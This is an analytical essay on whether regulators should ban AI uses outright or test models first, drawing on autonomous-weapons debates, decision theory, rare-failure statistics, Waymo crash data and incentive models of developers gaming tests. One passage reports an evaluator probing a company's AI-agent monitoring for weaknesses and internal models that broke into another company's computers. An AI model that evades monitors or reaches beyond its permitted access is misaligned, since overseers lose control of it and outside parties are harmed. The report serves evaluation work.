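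A test can easily miss that a model predicts a poor proxy for the outcome that matters. Police don't arrest everyone who commits a crime, and they arrest people of some races disproportionately, so a model that predicts re-arrest perfectly may predict crime badly. It would still get a perfect score on a test that also counted re-arrests. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, trace many failures to the early stage when developers decide what to predict, and warn that repairing the model afterwards may be impossible.

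Wang and colleagues conclude that any system in the class is illegitimate by default, and that whoever wants to deploy one should have to justify it. The flaws come from steps that every developer of such a system takes, so a new system will probably have them too, and campaigners shouldn't have to prove this each time. Developers' own figures are also a poor guide. The health technology company Epic said its sepsis prediction tool would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time. Researchers found in 2021 that it did so 63% of the time, while guessing would do so 50% of the time.

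About 60% of the 56 combinations of system and flaw rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, which Wang and colleagues attribute to developers' secrecy and a lack of research. The eight systems also aren't a random sample. The evidence seems enough to lower the prior for a new system in the class, but not to zero.

Wang and colleagues would let a developer go ahead if it can answer their 27 questions about the flaws. Their proposal is therefore a form of case-by-case evaluation in which refusal is the default, and it examines the whole decision process as well as the model. They would not worry much about a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday, because little depends on the decision. They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harms. Some versions of the precautionary principle are stricter.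 Kaivanto describes one that would keep an activity banned until science shows that the damage will not occur. Read literally, that version requires complete certainty.

Wang and colleagues argue mainly that the gain is small, and only partly that the fixed harm is large. In the 2024 journal version of their paper, they say the approach will "fail on its own terms". Defenders can reply that judges and hiring managers are also inconsistent and biased, and that a biased algorithm may be easier to correct than a biased person. Wang and colleagues accept that people have these faults, but they don't think prediction is the only alternative. A college could, for example, hold a lottery among applicants who meet a minimum standard.

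### Autonomous weapons

The claim that a use is wrong however well the machine works is most prominent in the debate over autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) defines these as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has activated them. The user can't determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where.

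Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, asked states to adopt moratoria on aspects of lethal autonomous robotics while they worked out a common policy (*Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, 2013). One of his concerns was that the robots might be unable to obey the laws of war, which depends on how well they work. But he also thought that deploying them might be unacceptable even if they did obey those laws, because there might be no adequate way to hold anyone legally accountable and because robots should not have the power of life and death over people. He explained that machines "lack morality and mortality" (JURIST, *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics*, 2013).

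The philosopher Peter Asaro, who helped to found a group that campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, turns the objection about life and death into a legal duty in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012). The law allows a state to override a person's right to life only under limited conditions. Asaro argues that a human must judge in every case whether those conditions hold, and that nobody may delegate this judgement to an automated process. He adds that similar arguments might apply to automated arrest, surveillance, deportation and eviction.

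Others describe the wrong as a violation of human dignity. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, notes that this argument has both supporters and critics. One difficulty is that an artillery crew may also kill people whom nobody considered individually. Asaro can answer that a person at least decided to shell that place at that time. But a person also decides to activate an autonomous weapon, so Asaro would have to specify how close to the killing the human decision must be.

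The accountability argument is less clearly about a harm that stays the same however well the model works. Criminal law usually punishes people who intended a wrong or knowingly risked it. A machine has no such state of mind, and Asaro thinks it could be unfair to blame an operator for behaviour the operator could not predict. *Warfare* (2026) replies that the operator still chose to use the weapon and may be the better person to blame, although this is less convincing when the machine does something unexpected. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes that commanders set directives in advance and take responsibility for what follows, without constant direct control. If that works, better procedures and more predictable machines would shrink the accountability gap, and testing could show how predictable a machine is.

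The roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best-known defender of the view that robots could fight more humanely than soldiers. Heyns summarises the argument that the technology, kept within proper bounds, might save lives on all sides, and that rejecting it altogether could mean failing to protect life. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the usual reason, that soldiers' emotions lead to civilian deaths and a properly programmed machine could apply the law more consistently. *Warfare* adds that up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person, whereas a machine's decisions may be easier to inspect. These figures show that soldiers' conduct is far from perfect, but not that any existing machine would match it.

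Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires states that have joined the protocol to determine, for each new weapon they develop or acquire, whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Asaro doubts that anyone can do this reliably for an autonomous weapon, because nobody can foresee how it will behave in a confused situation.

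Article 36 also doesn't settle the dispute about fixed harm, because it requires states to check only whether a weapon would break existing law. Asaro thinks the laws of war already implicitly require human judgement. If he is right, every fully autonomous weapon should fail the review, however well it performs in trials. Otherwise, a weapon could pass even though it did exactly what Heyns objected to, and only a new treaty could stop it, which is one reason Asaro wants one.

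The ICRC proposes two prohibitions on autonomous weapons. The first would rule out unpredictable weapons, notably because their effects are indiscriminate. A state would have to test a weapon to find out whether this rule covers it. The second would rule out using autonomous weapons against human beings, partly on ethical grounds, and would apply even to a perfectly predictable weapon.

States have not accepted either rule. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that they ended a week of talks in Geneva in November 2026 by agreeing to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. They did not commit to making it binding. *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (The News International, 2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The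 talks required consensus, so a single country could block a stronger text. Heyns had warned in 2013 that vested interests might prevent control once the weapons existed. Activists now say that armed drones have already struck targets independently in a few conflicts.

### Values that admit no trade-off

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would reject them no matter how many lives they saved. *The need for a preemptive prohibition on fully autonomous weapons* presents Human Rights Watch's view that letting machines decide who lives and dies would cross a fundamental moral line, even though greater autonomy can have "military and even humanitarian advantages". A value that someone will not trade for any amount of anything else is called a protected value. Kaivanto points out that such values violate continuity, one of the axioms of expected utility theory.

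Continuity concerns three outcomes, which an agent ranks as good, middling and bad. According to the axiom, there is some probability q, below 1, at which the agent is indifferent between the middling outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the good outcome with probability q and the bad one otherwise. Most people seem to accept this even when the bad outcome is death, since they will drive to a restaurant despite a tiny risk of a fatal crash. If the middling outcome has a utility of 0 and the good one a utility of 1, the utility of the bad outcome, u, must satisfy

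0 = q × 1 + (1 − q) × u, so u = −q/(1 − q).

Someone who is indifferent to the gamble at q = 0.99 gives the bad outcome a utility of −99, and someone who is indifferent at q = 0.999999 gives it about −1 million. Someone with a protected value refuses the gamble at every q below 1, so no finite utility is low enough for the bad outcome.

It makes more sense to rank policies first by their chance of violating the value, and to use ordinary utility only to break ties, than to assign a violation a utility of minus infinity. With minus infinity, a policy with a 1% chance of a violation would be exactly as bad as one with a 50% chance, and since few policies carry no risk at all, the agent could hardly ever choose between them. The theorem about free information still holds under this ranking, because its proof requires only that the ranking of options be preserved when the contributions from each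 test result are added up.

A protected value doesn't by itself justify refusing to test. Suppose a legislator's protected value is that the army must not kill civilians. Some weapons would kill fewer civilians than others, so this legislator should very much want test results. Testing is useless only if the use itself violates the value, as it does for someone who believes that a machine must never decide to kill a person. Every autonomous weapon aimed at people violates that value, whatever its test results.

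Kaivanto finds protected values among supporters of innovation too. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argues that speculative concerns should not hold back the concrete benefits of AI. Read strictly, this position forbids trading innovation for safety, while the strictest form of precaution forbids the reverse. Two groups with such opposite values can't settle their dispute by estimating harms and benefits more carefully.

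### Whether performance could justify the use

A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, will object that even if the harm is fixed, the benefit depends on how well the model works, so we still need to measure what a ban would give up. Suppose soldiers would kill 100 civilians in a campaign and autonomous weapons would kill 40. A supporter of a ban must then claim that the fixed harm is worse than 60 deaths, or worse than 95 if later weapons would kill only 5.

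Part of the answer is also consequentialist. Asaro wants engineers to help human decision-makers act more ethically, and the same sensors and software could advise a soldier who makes the final decision. If soldiers with that help would kill 50 civilians, full autonomy saves 10 lives rather than 60. Autonomy may also make wars more frequent, because, Asaro argues, weapons that keep a country's own soldiers out of danger make it politically easier to go to war. This harm probably grows as the weapons improve. But a country that gives up autonomous weapons may have to fight one that hasn't.

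The rights-based reply is that if people have a right that a human being decide whether to kill them, a state may not violate it to save others, just as a hospital may not kill one patient to give organs to five. Asaro's duty limits what a state may do in the same way, whatever the total number of deaths. The consequentialist can answer that the civilians whom a ban leaves unprotected also have a right to life, although defenders of the duty usually distinguish violating a right from failing to prevent a death.

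A legislator who is unsure which side is right can't give the duty infinite weight, because even a 1% chance that it exists would then outweigh any number of lives. If the weight is finite, how well the weapons perform matters again, and the relevant figure in this example is the 10 extra lives that autonomy saves compared with assisted soldiers. That figure is likely to be small when a person has time to check the target. It could be large in defence against incoming missiles, where waiting for a person might be fatal, but those targets aren't people, so the ICRC's ban on targeting people would not cover them.

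## What testing costs and how much it can show

For most uses, the value of a deployment depends on how well the model works, and finding that out takes money, staff and time. If a test takes more resources than its result is worth, it is better to refuse every model without testing it, even if the test would sometimes have changed the decision.

### When a test is worth its price

Let V be the value of information from testing one model, c the cost of one test, and K the cost of building the testing regime, which includes designing the test, hiring staff and giving them legal powers. If the regulator would otherwise ban the use, testing N models is better than the ban when

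N(V − c) > K.

In the running example, where 20% of models are acceptable and an unacceptable one does 2 units of damage, V is 0.10. Suppose each test costs 0.04 units and running the regime costs another 3 units in total. Testing then beats a ban if developers submit more than 50 models. If each test costs 0.10 units or more, testing can't beat a ban however many models they submit.

Testing also delays deployment. Suppose a model is useful for two years before a better one replaces it, and testing takes three months. The regulator loses an eighth of the 0.10, which leaves 0.0875. Delay alone can't make testing worse than a ban, because a ban keeps the model out for the whole two years.

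A regulator can save money by giving every model a cheap test and reserving an expensive test for the models that pass. In the example, 22% of models pass the first test, so a second test that costs 0.10 adds only 0.022 to the average cost per model. A second test can also make up for a weak first test. When an unacceptable model does 50 units of damage, the regulator needs a likelihood ratio of 200, but the first test's ratio is only 18. Two such tests whose errors are independent have a combined likelihood ratio of 18 × 18 = 324, and together they are worth 0.062 per model.

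The assumption that tests err independently is a strong one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the same assumption about backup programs that separate teams write for the same task. These programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for every team. Similarly, two tests of a therapy chatbot could miss the same unusual kind of client.

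### Rules, standards and the number of cases

The number of cases also matters in the economic analysis of law. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers settle before people act, from standards, whose content a judge or official supplies afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Rules usually take more work to write, because someone has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards usually take more work to apply, because drivers have to guess what a judge will think reasonable and the judge has to decide each case afresh. If the same question will come up thousands of times, it takes less work to answer it once, in a rule. If cases are rare or very different, much of the work of writing a rule would go into situations that never arise.

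A ban on AI therapy is a rule, while asking experts whether each chatbot is "safe and effective" applies a standard. Even if frequent cases favour a rule, they don't necessarily favour the ban, because a test with published pass marks is also a rule. Such a test is expensive to write because the regulator has to find out what makes a chatbot acceptable, while a ban is cheap because the legislature skips that research.

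The next table gives invented figures for all three options. Expert review costs 0.5 units to set up and 0.07 per model, and a written test costs 5 to set up and 0.02 per model. Both are as accurate as the test in the running example.

| Models that apply | Ban | Expert review | Written test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| 50 | 0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 200 | 0 | +5.5 | +11.0 |

As more models apply, the best option changes from the ban to the written test. The best option also depends on how varied the models are. If the 200 models were for ten quite different kinds of therapy and each kind needed its own written test, the written tests would have a total value of −34, and expert review would be the best option.

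Kaplow adds that people are more likely to obey a law if they can easily work out how it applies to them, which favours the ban. The owner of a clinic in Illinois can read that AI is not allowed to conduct therapy and needs little further advice, but would find it much harder to predict an expert panel's verdict on a particular chatbot.

Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, find that a regulator who waits before fixing the requirements can set better ones, because what companies do in the meantime reveals their costs. But companies that are large relative to the market will act strategically to influence the eventual standard, which they can't do with a rule that is already fixed. This could be a serious problem in AI if a few developers supply most of the underlying models.

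### How many clean trials a rare harm requires

Some harms are so rare that even a large test will probably miss them. Suppose a model fails dangerously in a fraction r of its conversations, and that the failures are independent of one another. The chance of n conversations without a dangerous failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. By a common convention, statisticians rule out a failure rate if it would give a clean run this long less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − r)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

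n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − r) ≈ 3/r,

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − r) is about −r when r is small. After n clean trials, then, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To rule out a rate of one in a million, a tester needs about three million clean trials. If one failure turns up along the way, the number rises to about 4.7 million.

Physicians check 1,250 renewals in the first two stages of Utah's test of Legion's prescription system. If none of them is dangerous, the state can rule out a rate of dangerous renewals above roughly 1 in 420, which would still allow about 240 in every 100,000. The test is much better at measuring ordinary disagreements between the physicians and the system, which are common enough to appear in a sample of this size.

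The size of a test limits its likelihood ratio. Suppose that unacceptable therapy chatbots cause a death once in 100,000 conversations and acceptable ones never do. A regulator tests each chatbot on simulated clients and refuses any that gives a fatal response.

| Simulated conversations | Unacceptable models that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 300,000 | 5% | 20 |
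| 530,000 | 0.5% | 200 |

The regulator learns almost nothing about this harm from 10,000 conversations. A pass on a test of just over 530,000 conversations could justify deployment even when an unacceptable model does 50 units of damage.

A computer can run half a million conversations, but the formula also requires them to resemble real ones. If a developer invents 50 clients and simulates each of them 10,000 times, the developer may learn little about how the model treats other kinds of client. It is also doubtful that failures would be independent after release, since every copy of a model has the same faults and an unusual event could trigger them in thousands of conversations at once.

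The 95% level is only a convention, and a regulator who maximises expected utility doesn't need it. That regulator also uses the prior, which may affect the decision more than the test results do when the harm is rare.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers met this limit in aviation, where some safety-critical equipment must fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini consider an engineer who starts with no belief about how reliable a program is and then runs it for t hours without a failure. The chance that it will then run for another u hours without failing is t/(t + u), so there is an even chance of another t hours. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the engineer must first test the program for a billion hours without a failure. That is about 114,000 years, or 114 years with 1,000 copies running at once.

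An engineer who starts with stronger beliefs can test for less time, but must then justify those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the target is a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, so the engineer must more or less believe that the program meets the target before testing it. The company's good record on earlier programs helps only a little. After n successes in n projects, someone who began with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten. An AI developer with ten harmless releases would deserve about the same trust, and probably less if the next model is very different.

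Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, return to the problem and list the choices it leaves. People can deploy such a system with limited confidence in its safety, decide not to deploy it, or accept a less demanding requirement, at least at first. Littlewood and Strigini regard the last choice as a political decision about acceptable risk. How demanding the requirement should be depends partly on what the system would replace. Human surgeons make a fair number of mistakes, so the 1993 paper suggests that even a moderately dependable surgical robot would often reduce the risk.

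Driverless cars later raised the same problem. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to travel to show how their safety compared with that of American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

| What the cars must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
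| A rate 20% below human drivers' | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not prove the cars safe before the public used them. They recommended other methods, such as simulation, along with pilot schemes and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

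Data from real fleets has since settled much of the question about injuries. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its own figures, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. An independent study, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million miles. This advantage was easier to detect than the 20% Kalra and Paddock had considered because it was much larger.

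The evidence about deaths is weaker. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that cause "serious injury or worse", a category that includes both deaths and incapacitating injuries. Its total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman estimated that Waymo would need about 20 years without a fatality, at the deployment rate of the time, to show that its cars were as safe as the average driver. The fleet has since grown a great deal, and it drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026. At that rate, it would drive 275 million miles in less than a year and a half.

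Waymo's cars have driven enough miles in Atlanta to show that they have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but not enough to show that they have fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. By March 2026 they had driven 5.4 million miles there and had about 5 injury crashes. Human drivers would have had about 36 over that distance. The cars had no crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 1.2 expected for human drivers, but a fleet that was only as safe as human drivers would have had a 29% chance of having none.

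A regulator could reasonably infer from a fall in injuries that deaths have fallen too, because the same kinds of collision cause both. It is less clear that a therapy chatbot's everyday mistakes would predict its behaviour with a suicidal client. According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped, so the results may not carry over to other roads.

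This evidence required data collection and analysis as well as driving. Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, but other companies don't, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. Its researchers also had to remove duplicate reports and decide which crashes a person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads met that standard. IIHS concludes that the current data collection system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. A regulator who plans to approve a model provisionally and watch what happens should include the cost of a better system in K.

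### What evaluations cost in 2026

Evaluators rarely publish their prices, so staff time is a better guide to the cost of testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two occasions when outside evaluators worked inside an AI company. In March 2026, one person from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. The evaluator found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its internal models had broken into another company's computers.

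At a hypothetical rate of $300 an hour, three weeks of one evaluator's time would cost $36,000. The company's staff must also spend time on the assessment, which may slow other work. Both assessments were narrow, and at OpenAI the evaluators could not query the model. A thorough assessment would cost much more. Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

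These assessments covered how companies control their models, not whether a model suits a particular use. The second question can take less work to answer. If a physician needs five minutes to check a renewal, checking the first 1,250 renewals in Utah's test of Legion would take physicians about 104 hours.

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that developers of an average high-risk system, costing about €170,000, would pay €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together these come to between 5% and 9% of the system's price. The estimate predates the final law and the current generation of AI, and paying for compliance does not guarantee a test that can detect rare harms.

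In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of confidence for audits of the most advanced AI companies. At the lowest level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible, so a regulator who needs that much confidence can compare a ban only with the weaker audits available today.

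A test result also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies change the model, the software around it or both. They want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and they want new reviews after a major release or a serious incident.

Retesting a model after each update multiplies c. Suppose a developer releases four versions in a year, and the 0.10 in the running example is the value of testing for that whole year. Four full tests at 0.04 each would cost 0.16, so a ban would be better. If one full test and a shorter check at 0.01 for each of the three updates were enough, the total would be 0.07 and testing would be worthwhile. The regulator has to judge when the shorter check is enough. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another,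 possibly a worse one, and that only a long run without failures can give much confidence that this hasn't happened. If so, three million trials of the old version without a failure may provide little evidence about the updated one.

### Spreading and cutting the cost

Many deployments can share one test result. Suppose testing a therapy chatbot costs 0.04 units and is worth 0.10 units in total to the 50 clinics that want to use it. Each clinic gains only 0.002, so none would pay for its own test. A state that tests the chatbot once and publishes the result produces a net gain of 0.06. A small buyer can therefore be right to rule out a use without testing, even when a state with the same beliefs should test first.

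The developer can spread the cost of a test over several clinics only if the clinics are similar. Littlewood and Strigini note that a program's reliability depends on where people use it, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. A result from clinics that treat mild anxiety may not hold in a clinic that treats psychosis. If the uses are unrelated, such as therapy and tax advice, the developer can spread only the cost of the parts of the test that concern the model itself.

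Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that faster computers allowed far more simulated testing than had been feasible twenty years earlier. The doubt then shifted to whether the test equipment could be trusted, including the part that decides whether each answer is right. AI will probably make even more testing feasible, since one model can play the client in a simulated therapy session and another can grade the conversation. (Whether a chatbot can tell such a simulation from a real session is a separate problem.) If the grading model misses one dangerous answer in five at random, the tester needs 25% more conversations to compensate. But if it misses every dangerous answer of a certain kind, no number of conversations will reveal that kind of failure.

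In the assessment at OpenAI, the evaluators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. People can check a sample of an AI grader's decisions, but if the harm occurs in one case in a million, the sample will almost never contain an example.

Even an expensive test may cost little compared with the benefits that a ban gives up. Waymo estimates that over 270 million miles, its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. If a law had kept the cars off public roads until Waymo proved that they had a lower death rate, most or all of that reduction would have been lost.

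A regulator should compare the cost of a test with the value of the test, which is smaller than the benefit of a good model. Suppose that each year an acceptable therapy chatbot would help 5,000 of the people in Utah who lack adequate behavioural health care, and that the help is worth $500 to each of them, or $2.5 million in total. Suppose also that an unacceptable chatbot would do $5 million of damage. With the other figures from the running example, testing one chatbot is worth a tenth of the benefit, or $250,000, which is about seven times the cost of the $36,000 assessment. But if an unacceptable chatbot would do $125 million of damage, 50 times the benefit of an acceptable one, the state would need a more accurate test to justify lifting the ban.

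## How developers choose what to submit and how to pass

The calculations so far assume a fixed supply of models. In the running example, 20% of the models that reach the regulator are acceptable, whatever the test. But developers decide which models to submit, and they usually know more about those models than the regulator does. An easy test attracts developers who hope to pass by luck, while a strict or expensive one can keep them away. Developers can also work on passing the test instead of improving the model.

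### When a bad product is worth submitting

In an example from *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024), a drug company can pay $10 million for a clinical trial that leads to approval for 80% of effective drugs and 5% of ineffective ones. The company knows whether its drug is effective, but the regulator doesn't.

Suppose a trial costs $10 million and passes 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug can expect $5 million from the trial and would lose $5 million on average. It doesn't apply, so every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company can expect $50 million and an average profit of $40 million, so it does apply. If there are 20 ineffective drugs for each effective one, the regulator then approves on average 20 × 0.05 = 1 ineffective drug for every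 0.8 effective ones. About 56% of approved drugs don't work, even though the trial is as accurate as it was when approval was worth $100 million.

Let A be the cost of applying, R the profit from approval before subtracting that cost, and f, as before, the share of unacceptable products that pass. A company that knows its product is unacceptable, and cares only about average profit, will stay away if f × R is less than A. The regulator therefore deters such companies when

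f < A/R.

The economist Aleksey Tetenov derived this condition. His paper *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016) puts the ratio of trial cost to profit at around 15% for an average drug in the last stage of clinical trials. His lecture slides, *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (2017), calculate it by dividing an average trial cost of $119.2 million by an average profit of $802 million. The best-selling tenth of drugs sell 5.5 times as much as the average, so their ratio is only 2.7%. A single test with a 5% false-approval rate would therefore deter a company with an ineffective drug of average sales potential, but not one with a potential bestseller. In the example from Bates and colleagues, the ratio is 1% when approval is worth $1 billion, and cutting the false-approval rate to 0.5% would restore deterrence.

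### A pass means more when bad applicants stay away

Deterrence can make a test useful without making it more accurate. In the running example, the test passes 90% of acceptable models and 5% of unacceptable ones, and it was worth nothing when an unacceptable model would do 50 units of damage. Suppose developers know which kind of model they have, and applying costs them 10% of the profit from approval. Developers of unacceptable models then don't apply, because a 5% chance of that profit is worth less than the cost of applying. Every model that passes is therefore acceptable, and the policy is worth 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 units for each model that developers might have submitted, compared with 0 for a ban.

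This result is sensitive to developers' mistakes about their own models. If more than 9% of the developers with unacceptable models applied anyway, perhaps from overconfidence, the damage would outweigh the 0.18 and the ban would be better.

Deterrence also matters for a regulator who judges each policy by its worst possible result. An earlier version of Tetenov's paper, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (2014), shows that if applicants don't respond to the test, this regulator must reject everything, because any other rule sometimes approves a bad product. If they do respond and f is below A/R, the worst result of testing is zero, because no one submits a bad product. Testing is then as good as a ban in the worst case and better whenever someone has a good product. A regulator with a prior would be a little less strict than full deterrence requires. Some slightly bad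 products would get through, but good ones would pass more often.

Developers are often unsure whether their model is acceptable, but their decision to apply is evidence of what they believe. With A at $10 million and R at $100 million, a developer should apply only if it thinks it has at least a 10% chance of approval. If the test passes 1% of unacceptable models, the chance that the developer's model is unacceptable and passes is at most 1%. So if developers' beliefs are accurate on average, no more than a tenth of approvals are wrong. With R at $1 billion, a 1% chance of approval is enough to justify applying, and the argument doesn't limit the share of approvals that are wrong. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) proves a tighter bound and extends it to companies that dislike risk. Such companies need a higher chance of approval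 before they apply, so they are easier to deter, but some with good products won't apply either.

### What very large profits imply for a ban

Bates and colleagues apply the condition to three simplified versions of the FDA's rules for approving drugs, assuming the trials cost $50 million in total. The table shows the average profit or loss from submitting a drug that does nothing.

| Rule for approval | Ineffective drugs approved | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
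|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial with a stricter pass mark | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| At least one success in two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

Even the strictest rule, which approves about one ineffective drug in 1,600, does not deter bluffing when approval is worth $100 billion. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for a doubtful drug, all of which would make bluffing less attractive.

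None of these papers discusses banning an AI use, but the condition seems relevant to bans. Applying with an AI model may cost so little compared with the profit from approval that no feasible test has a false-approval rate low enough to deter bad applicants. If an assessment costs the developer of a therapy chatbot $500,000 and approval is worth $500 million, the regulator needs a test that passes fewer than one unacceptable chatbot in 1,000.

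A longer test can reach that rate if failures are random. For chatbots that cause a death once in 100,000 conversations, about 690,000 realistic simulated conversations would be enough. But suppose 1% of unacceptable chatbots are dangerous only to a kind of client the simulation leaves out. Those chatbots will pass no matter how long the test runs, so f can't fall below 1%. Deterrence then fails for any developer that could earn more than 100 times its cost of applying, which is $50 million here.

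If a regulator can't deter bad applicants, it still has to estimate how many would apply before it can justify a ban. The running example has four unacceptable models for each acceptable one. When an unacceptable model does 2 units of damage, a pass on the test justifies deployment as long as at least 10% of the submitted models are acceptable, which means at most nine unacceptable models for each acceptable one. If the prospect of approval pushed the ratio above nine, the test would be worth nothing and the regulator would save money by banning the use.

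Tetenov thinks the supply of bad proposals may be almost unlimited because they take little effort to produce. That is plausible for therapy chatbots, since a small company can write new instructions for somebody else's model in an afternoon. It is much less plausible for uses that require a company to train its own large model. The regulator can't determine the supply by counting past applications because, as Tetenov points out, they don't show how many people the rule deterred, and under a ban nobody applies at all.

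### Choosing the size of a trial and when to stop

The simple condition assumes that every applicant runs the same trial. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) lets companies choose how many people to test. A company with an ineffective product chooses the smallest trial the rules allow, because a larger one costs more and is less likely to be passed by luck. The minimum trial size therefore helps deter such companies.

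Hossain and colleagues find a critical pass mark, at which a product as good as the existing ones would break even. If the regulator is at least that strict, no company with a worse product applies, so there are no wrong approvals. Any further strictness only keeps out more good products. For a cancer drug with revenue of about $5 billion, the critical false-approval rate is between 10% and 20%, so the usual 5% is stricter than deterrence requires.

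A ban works like a pass mark that nobody can meet. In this model, it is never better than the critical pass mark, because it prevents no additional wrong approvals and blocks every good product. Anyone defending a ban therefore has to show that one of the model's assumptions fails. The assumptions most likely to fail are that companies know how good their products are and that they don't manipulate the test.

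*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) models an applicant who watches the results arrive and can stop at any time. This describes AI testing well, because running another thousand simulated conversations may cost almost nothing. With an ordinary 5% test, a developer who checks the result after every batch and stops at the first pass has well over a 5% chance of getting a bad model through.

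Their solution replaces the pass mark with a running score of the evidence. The score starts at 1 and, for an unacceptable product, doesn't rise on average. Such a product therefore has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching a score of 100, however often the developer looks. If entering costs $10 million, the regulator can offer approval worth $1 billion at a score of 100, because a bad applicant can expect no more than $10 million back. The regulator can also split the reward into milestones, such as $200 million at a score of 40 and another $500 million at 100. Each payment divided by its score is $5 million, so the most a bad applicant can expect is again $10 million.

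Deterrence is therefore still possible when a trial stops early, but the regulator has to choose the scoring rule before the trial starts. Very large profits are still a problem under this rule, since approval worth 1,000 times the entry cost requires a score of 1,000.

### Trying many variants and training on the test

A bad applicant that pays the full cost of every application gains nothing by applying repeatedly, because each application loses money on average. But an AI developer can often avoid most of that cost by changing the last stage of training to make many versions of a model, testing them all and submitting the best.

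Suppose a developer has 27 unacceptable variants, each with an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or 75%. A developer with 27 acceptable variants is almost certain to get a pass, so the likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 18 to about 1.3. With a ratio that low, the test is worthless in the running example, even when an unacceptable model does only 2 units of damage. Real variants resemble one another, so the effect would be smaller, but the regulator may not know by how much.

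Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, work out when a regulator should correct for multiple attempts. If costs rise in proportion to the number of attempts, the regulator doesn't need to correct. If extra attempts are free, it should divide the permitted error rate by the number of attempts, which here lowers the rate from 5% to 0.19% per variant. The regulator can do this only if it knows how many variants the developer tried.

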